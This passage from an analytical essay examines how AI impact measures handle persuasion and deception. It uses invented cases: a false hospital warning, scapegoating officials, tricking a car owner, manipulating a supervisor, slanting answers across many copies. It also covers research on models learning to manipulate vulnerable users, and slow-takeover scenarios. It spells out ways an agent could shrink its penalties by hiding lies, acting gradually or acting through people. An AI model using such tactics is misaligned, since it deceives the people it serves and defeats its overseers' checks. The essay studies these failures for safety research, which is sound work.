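When the probability of discovery, p, is 50%, the penalty is 0.505. It falls to 0.109 at 10% and 0.020 at 1%. If discovery is impossible, the penalty is 0.010, the same as for the honest report. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by telling fewer lies or by hiding them better. Hiding them may be easier for an agent that is good at predicting what people will notice.

The penalty is small if the lie is discovered late. Suppose the board is certain to discover the lie and shut the agent down, but only after 30 steps. With a 10% discount per step, the rewards after that point make up about 4% of what the agent could have earned, so the penalty is about 0.05. By then, the laboratory might have had its licence for most of the 30 steps.

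People can also punish honest agents. If managers who are tired of delays are 10% likely to switch off an agent that reports two failed tests, the honest report has the same penalty of 0.109 as a lie with a 10% chance of discovery. The penalty reflects what people will punish, which is some guide to what they value, but a poor one when they dislike bad news.

Turner accepted that an agent might still do small bad things if it was practically sure nobody would find out, and he did not claim that this mechanism would expose hidden misconduct. The mechanism could be valuable alongside good auditing. Auditors who raised the chance of immediate discovery from 1% to 50% would make the penalty for a misleading report about 25 times as large. Most of the deterrence would then come from the auditors, who would have to remain independent of the agent they audit.

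### Harm without a motive of power

*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* acknowledges exceptions to its conjecture, such as "evil" goals that value harm for its own sake and an AI that accidentally starts a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. It also sets aside the wider effects of many people deploying similar agents. These exceptions cover several of the more likely ways harmful persuasion could begin.

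Sometimes an agent's task is to persuade, as when a campaign rewards it for every voter it wins over. Turner told AXRP that one might penalise an agent for greatly increasing its ability to achieve its main goal, but not for making the widgets it was built to make. By that reasoning, the campaign's agent would not be penalised for winning voters. It could change millions of minds with false claims and finish the campaign with no more access or money than it had at the start.

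An operator can also keep the power for himself. In the net neutrality case, lead-generation firms fabricated comments for a fee, and any influence the comments had would have benefited their clients. An AI doing the same work would finish with the same computers and accounts it had before. AUP might register a change if the client won high office and the agent could use him to pursue its other goals, but the agent's attainable utilities would barely change if he sent it back to writing press releases.

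Errors are even harder for AUP to detect, because the agent computes the penalty from its own model of the world. An adviser that wrongly believes a vaccine is dangerous would expect its warning to save lives and take a little time, so its penalty would be the same as for correct advice.

A reasonable defence of AUP is that an agent usually needs great reach to cause a catastrophe by mistake, and AUP would discourage it from acquiring that reach. An agent with ten users, for example, can't mislead a country. But AUP compares each action with doing nothing, so it penalises gaining power rather than having it. An assistant that hundreds of millions of people consult every week already has that reach when the calculation begins.

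Training on users' approval combines several of these problems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings that resembled ordinary use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

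The result shows that a preference for good ratings can be enough to produce manipulation, without any plan to gain power. Since the users were simulated, it doesn't show how many real people would be vulnerable. A test of the model's average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation, since 98 of every 100 conversations would look normal. AUP could miss it too, because one more satisfied user makes almost no difference to what the model could achieve on five unrelated goals.

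Approval also works against Turner's mechanism when an agent persuades people. An agent that expects people to switch it off when they disapprove has a reason to keep them happy, and successful manipulation does keep them happy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers as better and put more trust in the models that gave them.

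This kind of trust can later turn into power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only talk gains influence over what happens as its user stops second-guessing it. Checking before launch that no single answer can do much harm is therefore inadequate, because the conversations change how much harm an answer can do. AUP can partly detect this, since a user who follows advice without question extends what the agent can achieve. But an honest adviser that earns the same trust by being right increases its attainable utilities just as much, so AUP would penalise it as heavily as a manipulative one.

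By 2021, Turner had become less enthusiastic about using AUP on very capable systems. He told AXRP that competition would push companies to allow their agents more and more impact. He also said that the approach doesn't address whether training produces a system that pursues the goal its designers specified. This second problem applies to a manipulative habit that a model picks up from user ratings, because adding a penalty to the formula helps only if training makes the model respond to it.

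### Counting power in bits

Attainable utility is only one way to measure power. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment, which is the amount of information an agent's choice of action carries about what happens next:

E = max I(A; S′)

A is the action and S′ is the state that follows. I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over how often the agent chooses each action. If each action has only one possible outcome, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

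A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent one bit of empowerment, the same as the switch for a desk lamp. An agent that can choose among 1,024 pictures for a computer's desktop has ten bits. A penalty on empowerment would therefore weigh the choice of pictures ten times as heavily as control over the blackout.

Persuasion can score even lower than the lamp, because people are hard to predict. In the earlier invented example, an agent had a 27% chance of reversing a board's rejection of a dangerous project. If the board would certainly reject the project without lobbying, the agent's choice of whether to lobby carries at most about 0.16 bits of information about the decision, roughly a sixth of what the lamp switch carries. If the board always followed the agent's advice, the figure would rise to one bit, whether the project was a greenhouse or a virus laboratory.

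In a reply to a reader of *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner argued that the ability to achieve goals in general is a better notion of power than empowerment, both intuitively and technically. This notion takes account of what depends on an outcome. For example, if the agent's auxiliary goals need electricity from the grid, a blackout affects all of them. But these are still the agent's goals, so an agent with its own generator might lose nothing.

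### Scores from outside overseers

The structure of AUP doesn't require attainable utilities. In Calibrated Collective Oversight, Overman and Bayati replace them with any scores that can help to judge an action. A score might come from a small language model that rates how honest the action is. The penalty has the same form as before, with a score qᵢ from each overseer in place of Qᵢ:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

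The agent chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own rating of how useful the action is. Instead of fixing λ in advance, the method changes it after every action:

next λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm the last action did, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η scales each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an action with ℓ = 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near one in 20.

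Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or betraying others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, oversaw it. Each overseer rated the possible actions on one subject: harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. The default action a₀ was the one with the fewest violations. The results below come from ten runs of 100 steps each in one game.

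| Setting | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed far fewer violations without losing reward, but at 5% it lost over a quarter of its reward. The rates cover violations of every kind, so they don't show how much deception fell. Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, in separate calls that followed the benchmark's labelling scheme, so any blind spot it has as a player could also affect the counts.

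For persuasion, this improves on AUP because an overseer that rates honesty can score a misleading report differently from an honest one, even if neither changes the agent's power. The measure is no longer value-agnostic, because the researchers chose to protect honesty, autonomy and trust. That may be a reasonable trade-off, since naming these things is easier than specifying all of human values.

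The absolute difference can still penalize an honest report as much as a misleading one. Suppose, with invented scores, that the honesty overseer gives silence 5 out of 10, the honest report 9 and the misleading report 1. Both reports differ from silence by 4, so they get the same penalty. If the overseer instead gives silence 9, because saying nothing involves no lies, the honest report gets no penalty and the misleading one gets a penalty of 8. Whether the method can distinguish truth from deception here depends on how the overseer rates silence.

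The overseers must also be able to recognise deception. An overseer that has never heard of the two failed tests may think a summary that omits them is honest. Overman and Bayati show that if every harmful action has a penalty Δ of at least κ, and no action is more useful than the default by more than B, then a λ of B/κ is high enough to block all the harmful ones. With B = 5, that λ is 5 if κ is 1, but 500 if the overseers barely notice the deception and κ is 0.01. A λ of 500 would probably block most useful actions too, and if the overseers notice nothing, no λ is high enough.

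Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate of violations and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A designer might accept a violation in one of every 20 game moves, but not in one of every 20 licences for virus laboratories. The method also adjusts λ after the harm has occurred, which is too late if a single approval can cause a catastrophe.

Their guarantee allows for bounded delays and random errors in reports of harm. Successful deception produces a different kind of error. If nobody discovers that a summary was misleading, the method records ℓ = 0 and lowers λ as though the agent had been honest. With a 5% target and η = 0.1, a hundred undiscovered lies lower λ by 0.5, which gives the agent more freedom to lie again.

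## Who is charged for what persuaded people do

When people an agent has persuaded do harm, an impact measure penalises the agent only if the measure counts their choices among the agent's effects. Whether it does depends largely on the baseline.

### A false warning and a closed hospital

Suppose an agent manages a city's energy use and earns reward for the electricity it saves. The hospital uses more electricity than any other building. The agent could cut the hospital's power, but instead it sends the city's health officials a false warning that dangerous bacteria are growing in the hospital's pipes. The officials discuss the warning the next day and shut the hospital the day after. Suppose also that a closed hospital counts as a deviation of 50 and the message itself as zero.

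The inaction baseline is the state the city would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. In that state, nobody receives a warning and the hospital stays open. From the third day, the real city differs from the baseline by 50, and the difference lasts as long as the hospital is shut. The officials' decision counts as the agent's effect because they would not have made it without the warning. An agent that plans ahead can foresee this penalty before sending the warning.

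The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's action each day with doing nothing that day, starting from the city's current state. On the first day, the only difference between sending the warning and doing nothing is the message. By the third day the officials already have the warning and shut the hospital whether or not the agent does anything more, so the agent is never penalized for the closure.

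With a forecast added, the agent simulates two futures on the first day. In one, it sends the warning and then stops acting, and in the other, it does nothing. The officials shut the hospital only in the first, so the agent immediately receives a penalty of 50. The table assumes that the forecast counts the closure once.

| Day | What happens | Inaction baseline | Stepwise, no forecast | Stepwise, with forecast |
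|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sends the warning | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | The officials discuss it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The officials shut the hospital | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The hospital is still shut | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is accurate only if the agent's model of the officials is accurate. An agent that underestimates how persuasive it is will calculate too small a penalty. If the agent gives the officials a 10% chance of believing the warning, the expected penalty is 5 with λ at 1. A closure is worth 10 in saved electricity, so the expected reward is only 1 and the agent stays silent. But if it also collects, say, 10 for reporting a fault, whether or not a closure follows, the expected reward is 11 and it sends the warning.

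### What "doing nothing" means to other people

People also react when an agent does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein use a baseline world in which nobody switched the AI on. They imagine the switching signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, but concede that people whose AI failed to start would probably try again. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. Only its decisions can then make a visible difference.

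Neither precaution helps much with an agent that already advises a city. If the energy manager fell silent, the city would send an engineer, who might install a different agent. The measure would then compare the false warning with whatever that agent would have done. Alex Turner made much the same point about his own early work, noting that when an agent does nothing, people may well conclude that the design has failed and try another.

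Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that is driving on a motorway and would crash if it stopped acting. If the bacteria in the hospital's pipes are real, the baseline is a hospital that stays open while its patients fall ill. An honest warning closes the hospital, as the false one did, and also saves the patients. If the measure counts every change, good or bad, the honest warning gets the higher penalty.

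### Corrections and cover-ups

Suppose instead that the warning was an honest mistake, and on the second day the agent learns that a laboratory mixed up its samples. The agent should tell the officials at once. The inaction baseline gives it a reason to do so, because a correction keeps the hospital open and avoids the penalty.

Under the stepwise baseline with a forecast, the agent received a penalty of 50 when it sent the warning and can't undo that penalty. Worse, doing nothing on the second day now leads to a closed hospital, so a correction that keeps it open deviates from the baseline. A measure that counts changes in both directions, as AUP does, would penalize the correction as well.

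Lindner and colleagues describe a physical version. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.

*Daniel Filan Publishes Blog Post on Impact Measures* (2019), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), announced a collection of test cases that includes a much larger version of this problem. Filan, the AXRP interviewer, was then a graduate student at CHAI. In this test case, an agent has nearly finished building a nuclear power plant, which will soon start running and leak radiation unless the agent adds the safety features. Filan warns that an agent with a stepwise baseline may not add them, and that such agents will generally fail to prevent harm from their own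 past actions if they discover it late. This is a serious weakness in an agent that gives advice, because advisers often learn they were wrong only after someone has believed them.

The inaction baseline encourages cover-ups as well as corrections. Lindner and colleagues discuss another example, in which an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. An agent whose task is to deliver true warnings could similarly undo the beliefs it creates. Once the officials have read its warning about real bacteria, it can reduce its penalty by convincing them that the warning was a false alarm. The hospital then stays open and the patients fall ill, as they would have without the agent.

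Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that neither baseline was satisfactory. They suggested using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others. The agent would have to leave alone whatever follows from completing its task, but could undo its other effects. This would prevent the cover-up, since the closure follows from delivering the warning. For the same reason, it would also prevent the agent from correcting a mistaken warning.

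### Controlling people or acting through them

Before AUP, Turner worked on whitelisting, a measure that penalises every change except those its designers list as allowed. He noticed that this could give an agent a reason to stop people from making changes. He calls an agent *clingy* if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops others from having them.

To separate the agent's effects from everyone else's, he considered two ways of doing the subtraction. The first is essentially the inaction baseline:

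effects(agent acts, people respond to it) − effects(agent does nothing, people respond to that)

For the false warning, the hospital is shut in the first term and open in the second, so the agent pays for the closure. Turner objected that this ignores people's right to change their minds in response to what the agent does. His second version keeps their response the same on both sides:

effects(agent acts, people respond to it) − effects(agent does nothing, people behave as if it had acted)

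Now the officials shut the hospital in both terms, because in the second they act as if they had read the warning, even though nobody sent it. The closures cancel, so the agent receives no penalty for the lie.

The second version needs another change to handle cases where people can do something only because of what the agent did first. For example, the agent might push a vase within someone's reach, and that person might decide to break it. Turner therefore compared the two futures again at every step of the agent's plan. He counted only effects that also appear in the final outcome, so an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it is not penalized. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the agent can identify everyone who matters and predict them perfectly.

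Each approach gives the agent a bad incentive. Under the first rule, everything people do in response to the agent counts as its effect, so the agent does best when they do as little as possible. Suppose the city council wants to spend the money saved on electricity on two new clinics. It could not afford them without the agent, so the clinics count as the agent's effects, and the agent has a reason to talk the council out of building them.

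The second rule penalizes the agent 50 for cutting off the hospital's power and nothing for lying to the officials. If the closure is worth 10 in saved electricity and λ is 1, the agent lies. Turner calls this *scapegoating*, because the agent gets other people to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. It could also threaten them without penalty. He thought the two failures were the ends of a continuum rather than a defect of his particular formulas.

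Krakovna agreed that the incentive to act through people seemed potentially very bad, but she was less sure that penalizing the agent for people's reactions would lead it to freeze them in place. Freezing people is itself a large effect, so the penalty might simply encourage the agent to avoid undue influence on them. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset.

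She seems right about extreme forms of control. An agent that locked up the city council would change far more than the clinics do. Persuasion is a harder case for her because it can keep people passive while changing very little. One discouraging budget forecast might be enough to stop the clinics, and the city would then look exactly like the baseline.

Krakovna proposed a different trade-off, in which the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for manipulating people but gives it an incentive to undo its own work. The stepwise baseline removes that incentive but does not penalize manipulation whose effects come later. She wondered whether some combination of the two could avoid both problems.

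### From lighting a fire to provoking one

An obvious compromise is to make the agent responsible for some of people's reactions and not for others. Turner tested this idea on a small forest fire in California, which someone might cause in any of five ways:

- by lighting it openly
- by deliberately persuading another person to light it
- by inciting another person without meaning to, though perhaps predictably
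- by setting off a fairly complicated chain of events that convinces someone to light it
- by some tiny act whose effects happen to end in a fire

Most people would blame the first person much more than the last. Turner doubted that this difference is literally real, since in every case the fire happens if the person acts and doesn't otherwise. He suspected that the later cases seem less blameworthy because people are unsure what their actions will cause, whereas someone who knew every consequence in advance could not call any of them an accident.

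By this argument, the better an agent can predict people, the more responsible it is for what it persuades them to do. A writer whose clumsy wording incites a reader to start a fire was unlucky, but an agent that could predict the reader's response chose that outcome. The argument is weaker as a general account of responsibility, because people also care whether someone between the agent and the outcome made a free and informed choice. A newspaper that truthfully reports a minister's corruption can predict that he will resign, but few would say that the newspaper removed him.

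To use that distinction, a measure would have to recognise a free choice. Turner asked how to distinguish, without value judgements, between an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase and an agent that does something after which the person decides to break it. He doubted that a concise solution existed, though he had worked on the problem only briefly.

An impact measure can't decide whether to charge an agent for a person's action just by checking how strongly the agent influenced the person, or whether it said anything false. Threatening someone with a gun might raise the chance that they break the vase from 1% to 99%, but a good doctor might raise the chance that a diabetic takes insulin by just as much. Checking for falsehoods has the advantage of requiring facts and not values, and it would identify the warning about the hospital. But it would miss a threat that the agent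 means to carry out, and a safety summary that leaves out two failed tests but is accurate in every sentence.

### Testing the baselines

*Coercing Impact*, one of Filan's test cases, shows how these choices affect an agent's behaviour. The agent can make a tasty sandwich, release tiny robots that eat the world, or talk people into building and releasing the robots. Releasing the robots is the best way to achieve its goal, but making the sandwich is nearly as good. Filan wants the agent to make the sandwich, and he reported that every published method he knew of would lead it to do so. A stepwise measure can pass this test by comparing forecasts, because the robots that people build at the agent's urging appear only in the forecast where it speaks. Turner's second rule would let the agent persuade people to build and release the robots.

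*Pink Car* shows that an impact penalty can itself create a motive to deceive. An agent paints a car pink, as asked. The owner will notice and tell everyone online, which changes many computers and minds in ways that are hard to reverse. The agent could prevent this by tricking the owner into not noticing. Filan wants the agent to do nothing more after painting the car, but says that a measure which rewards similarity to a world without the agent will favour tricking the owner.

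Suppose painting the car earns 10, and the deviations are 6 for the owner's reaction and 1 for the trick. The measure ignores the paint, counts changes in both directions and has a λ of 1. Under the inaction baseline, it compares outcomes only once, at the end. The net rewards are as follows.

| What the agent does | Inaction baseline | Stepwise, with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paints the car and leaves the owner alone | 4 | 4 |
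| Paints the car, then tricks the owner | 9 | −3 |
| Tricks the owner, then paints the car | 9 | 9 |

In the second row, the stepwise agent is penalized 6 when it paints the car and 7 for the trick, because the trick also prevents the reaction that had become part of the baseline. This is an improvement, but the agent can get around it by deceiving the owner first, for example with a story about new garage lights that make every car look pink. When it then paints the car, the forecast includes no reaction, so the agent is penalized only for the story.

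In a discussion of this kind of planning with Turner, Krakovna noted that a stepwise agent with forecasts will prefer actions that people react to less. She thought this desirable overall, because the same property stops an agent from passing its impact through chains of small side effects. Turner agreed that a reasonable person would apply the rule well, but worried about agents that restrict people's reactions as tightly as possible in advance. The story about the lights is a mild example of such restriction.

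In *Supervisor Manipulation*, an agent gets one task a day. One evening it concludes that its supervisor will probably ask for something drastic the next day, such as a new ice age. It can wait for that request, or manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead.

Filan says the right answer may depend on whether the designers trust the supervisor or the impact measure more. Some people have argued for manipulation when a company has given the agent to many users, none of whom should be able to change the world that much. Filan is nearly certain that manipulation is wrong when the operator is trusted, such as one acting for a large group that has agreed to change the climate. He believed that every published method would fail this test in its default form.

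A reader asked whether most measures with a stepwise baseline would pass. Filan first said no, because in the baseline the supervisor asks for the ice age and the inactive agent ignores the request, so a future in which the agent obeys looks very different. He then corrected himself, noting that stepwise proposals often assume the agent stops acting after the current step in both of the futures they compare. Such an agent won't produce an ice age whatever the supervisor says, so tonight's forecasts contain no ice age for it to prevent.

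His correction removes one motive for manipulation, but the task reward can create another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that either task earns the agent 10, an ice age carries a penalty of 1,000, and changing the supervisor's mind tonight subtracts 2 from its total. If the agent waits, it will refuse the task tomorrow and earn 0, but if it manipulates the supervisor, it will set the table and finish with 8. An agent that adds up its rewards over several days will therefore manipulate the supervisor even with a stepwise baseline. The reader had raised a similar worry, that such an agent might still consider people's reactions when choosing among its future plans.

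### A breakfast that decides an election

In Filan's version of the breakfast case, *Apricots or Biscuits*, a swing voter named Charlie will eat apricots and vote for Alice if the agent isn't there. Charlie would prefer biscuits, and after eating them would vote for Bob, who would win. Filan says impact measures typically lead to Charlie eating apricots. Armstrong and Levinstein, who don't count such a breakfast as high impact, would have the agent make the biscuits. Filan is not so sure it should, because an agent that is allowed to settle many close decisions could have far too much influence over important features of the world, even if each one looks like an accident.

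Armstrong suggested a variation in which the agent can cook either a normal breakfast, after which Charlie votes for Norman, or a "mega-breakfast" that nobody else could make, after which Charlie votes for Meg. Filan's instinct is that the agent should cook the normal breakfast, and he thinks this also supports making apricots in the original case.

Some of the disagreement may be about what the agent knows. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the voter is unpredictable, so as far as the agent can tell, Bob's chances are about the same with either breakfast, and a penalty on changed probabilities is close to zero. In Filan's version, the breakfast determines the outcome. An agent that knew this would expect the biscuits to raise Bob's chances from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so the biscuits would have a high impact by Armstrong and Levinstein's own method.

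Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities, averaged over all the disturbances that don't come from the agent, though they knew of no measure that did so in practice. This suits persuasion fairly well. If the false warning raises the chance of a closure from 2% to 70%, the agent is penalized for the increase of 68 percentage points, and the 70% already accounts for the possibility that officials ignore the warning. But an equally convincing true warning would receive the same penalty.

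### Hiding people from the agent

One way to avoid this problem is to limit what the agent can predict about people. Filan mentions limiting its ability to foresee future tasks or to manipulate its supervisor. If the agent in his test case could not predict the next day's task, it would have no reason to change that task.

This works in that case because the hidden fact is useful only for manipulation, but a general limit on what an agent can predict would be risky. Lindner and colleagues oppose such limits because an agent needs its predictions to avoid side effects. They were discussing chaotic environments such as the weather, but their argument applies at least as well to people. If the energy manager can't foresee that officials will act on its warning, its forecast won't include the closure, and the penalty for lying will be zero.

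A designer could give the detailed model of people to the part of the system that calculates the penalty and withhold it from the part that chooses actions. Turner suspected that a better formula might involve some such difference in information, but he did not work it out. However, the penalties themselves carry information. An agent that receives a penalty of 50 for one wording and 5 for another has learned something about how the officials will respond.

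Filan's remaining option is to make the agent corrigible, meaning that it tries to remain open to correction. He contrasts this with a bicycle, which doesn't resist its rider but doesn't try to cooperate either. A corrigible agent would not interfere with the supervisor's choice, even when it expected to dislike the result. That would address the problem directly, but the protection would come from the agent's goals, not the impact measure.

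### Dividing the responsibility

Turner's other hunch was to use something like the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the people who produced it together. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(those before i, and i) − v(those before i)]

Here v is the harm that a group can cause, and φᵢ is contributor i's share. Suppose the hospital closes only if the agent sends its warning and one official signs an order. Whichever joins second adds the full harm of 50, and each joins second in one of the two possible sequences, so each has a share of 25. Under the inaction baseline, each would be charged the full 50 because the closure needed both, and the charges would total 100, twice the actual harm.

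Sharing responsibility avoids this double counting and weakens both of Turner's bad incentives, but removes neither. The agent is still penalized somewhat for what people do in response to it, and its penalty is still smaller when it acts through them than when it acts alone.

The shares also depend on how officials make decisions. If all five officials must sign, the agent adds the final contribution in only one order out of six, and its share falls to 8.3. With a task reward of 10 and λ at 1, that is too little to deter the lie. If any three signatures were enough, the agent's share would be 25 again, which would deter it. Requiring unanimity therefore lowers the penalty for deception by an agent that can convince all five, even though the requirement is supposed to make a bad closure less likely.

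A deeper objection is that the formula assigns equal shares to a liar and the official who believed the lie. It would also assign equal shares to a gunman and the person he forces to break a vase, if the vase breaks only when both act. Most people would put nearly all the blame on the liar and the gunman. Correcting the shares would require judging which choices were free, which Turner had hoped to avoid.

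### Dropping responsibility

Turner later decided that responsibility was a "red herring" in measuring impact. He was replying to a reader who asked who is to blame when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The reader pointed out that the answer depends on Carl's age, among other things, and that people settle such questions with complicated rules. The reader expected that impact measures would also need detailed knowledge of their surroundings to work in complex settings. Turner disagreed, citing evidence that simple measures already worked in complex environments.

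AUP measures only how the agent's own abilities have changed, so it doesn't need to determine who shut the hospital. An advantage over measures that compare states of the world is that the agent has less reason to stop the council from building clinics. The agent also has no special reason to lie to the officials rather than cut off the power itself, if both leave it with the same abilities. But when the closure doesn't affect those abilities, AUP gives almost no penalty for either action.

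Other people's actions can also distort AUP's comparison. The same reader pointed out that an agent could build a second agent, slightly worse than itself at some auxiliary goal, that would keep pursuing that goal even when the first did nothing. Doing nothing would then score almost as well on that goal as acting, which would shrink the penalty for acting. A person whom the agent had persuaded to pursue the goal could have the same effect, so AUP may still need a way to tell whether that person is acting independently.

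## Harm built up from many small influences

The energy manager closed a hospital with a single message. A popular assistant may never send a message with that much effect, but it sends an enormous number of messages. If an impact measure scores each action or each copy of the agent separately, every score can be close to zero while the total effect on people's beliefs is very large.

### A tenth of a percentage point

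Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users, and a slant in its answers makes each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to believe a false claim. The expected change per user is only 0.001 of a changed mind, but the total is large:

1,200,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,200,000 changed minds

Adding up the penalties doesn't solve the problem, because the rewards add up too. Suppose each changed mind counts as a deviation of 1. A neutral answer earns 1, and a slanted one earns 1.01 because users like it slightly better. The penalty for slanting is 0.001λ, so the agent prefers the neutral answer only if λ is above 10. But an answer that is certain to correct one mistaken belief earns about 1 and has a penalty of λ, so the agent stops giving such answers once λ passes about 1, well before it stops slanting.

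The harm can also be out of proportion to each contribution. Suppose 60 million of the users vote in a country where 50,000 switched votes would reverse the next election. If everyone who comes to believe the claim switches sides, the slant moves 60,000 votes and changes the government. A designer might tell the agent to ignore deviations below 0.01 so that trivial effects don't stop it from acting, but that would remove the penalty for the slant.

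Influence can build up in a similar way within one relationship. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* represents a user's reliance on an adviser by ε, the fraction of the user's behaviour that follows the advice:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how much reliance fades between messages. With invented values of 0.02 for η and 0.005 for δ, a user who starts by ignoring the adviser follows it 2% of the time after one message, 18% after ten and 74% after a hundred. In this model, a message can build reliance even when it recommends what the user would have done anyway, so a limit on how far each message changes behaviour can't detect the build-up, however strict it is.

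The paper also bounds a user's total loss over time. If an adviser can change the probabilities of what happens at each step by at most κ, and each step is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, the total loss is at most κ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With κ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 100, which is also the most the user could ever have had. The actual loss may be much smaller, but limiting the adviser to 1% per step is not enough for the formula to rule out the user losing everything.

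Short tests may miss this kind of influence too. In one of the paper's examples, the best strategy for an adviser rewarded for approval is to cultivate reliance when sessions last 16 rounds but not when they last 15. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, though it doesn't restore what the user has already lost.

### Starting again from zero

The stepwise inaction baseline has a similar weakness over time. Suppose an agent's answers lower public trust in a country's health agency by 0.1 points a week, starting from 80%. After 400 weeks, trust is at 40%. The penalty in the last week is the same as in the first, because the agent compares each answer with staying silent at the current level of trust, which already includes the earlier losses.

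If the penalty is proportional to the change, the weekly penalties at least add up to 40. But designers who mainly want to prevent catastrophes have good reason to penalize large changes more than proportionally. If the penalty is the square of the change, 400 weekly steps of 0.1 give a total penalty of 400 × 0.1², or 4, while the same fall in a single step gives 40², or 1,600. The agent can cut its penalty by a factor of 400 just by working slowly. An inaction baseline applied at the end would give 1,600 in both cases.

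### Fifty thousand copies

Companies run many copies of a model at once, which is a problem even for the inaction baseline. Suppose 50,000 copies of the slanted assistant serve the 60 million voters, so each copy talks to 1,200 people and switches 1.2 votes on average. Each copy's baseline is a world in which it stays silent and the other 49,999 carry on. The election has the same result in that world, so each copy correctly calculates that it did not change the result, even though the copies together reversed it.

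Dividing responsibility with the Shapley value would give every copy part of the blame. If the reversal counts as 100,000, each copy's share is 2. But slanting 1,200 answers earns the copy an extra 12, so with λ at 1 the share is too small to change its behaviour.

Treating the copies as one agent seems more accurate. They run the same model, so a slant in one is probably in all of them, and the useful comparison is with a world in which they all stay silent. Turner set aside the combined effects of many similar agents when arguing that power is what matters, so the argument offers little guidance on this case.

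### Accounts of a slow catastrophe

Some researchers think a global catastrophe could build up this way, without any single large act. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are not. A system can learn to make Bob vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping those that work, but it can't learn this way to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because that depends on what kind of society he wants and whether she would help create it.

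Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Police forces will try to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and will eventually do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Legislators will pass laws that seem to solve problems. People will correct these measures for a while, until the corrections become too complicated. They will then hand that job to AI systems as well, which will again pursue something measurable. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will get richer for a time.

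Tobias Baumann objected in the discussion of the post that organisations already pursue what they can measure, and that a generally intelligent AI should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not be bad at pursuing such goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with current methods, which involve trying many things and doing more of what works.

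Carl Shulman's criticism is probably stronger. He argued that a world only partly under human control would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to reverse it would soon lose almost everything. Christiano accepted that the slow phase might be brief, and has since said that power-seeking by misaligned AI is the main way the damage would become permanent. If so, a power penalty such as AUP might help at that stage. But Shulman's optimistic outcome requires people to recognise that they are being manipulated, and years of skilled persuasion could weaken that ability.

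Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that many smaller harms could weaken a society until an event it would once have survived destroys it. In her scenario, set in 2040, deepfakes and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance and unemployment have worn away trust in institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. The false stories people already believe make it harder to restore order, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

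The cyberattack is a large physical act, so an impact measure might well penalise it. But recovery is so difficult because of the years of propaganda before the attack, which a measure that penalised only the cyberattack would miss.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent.

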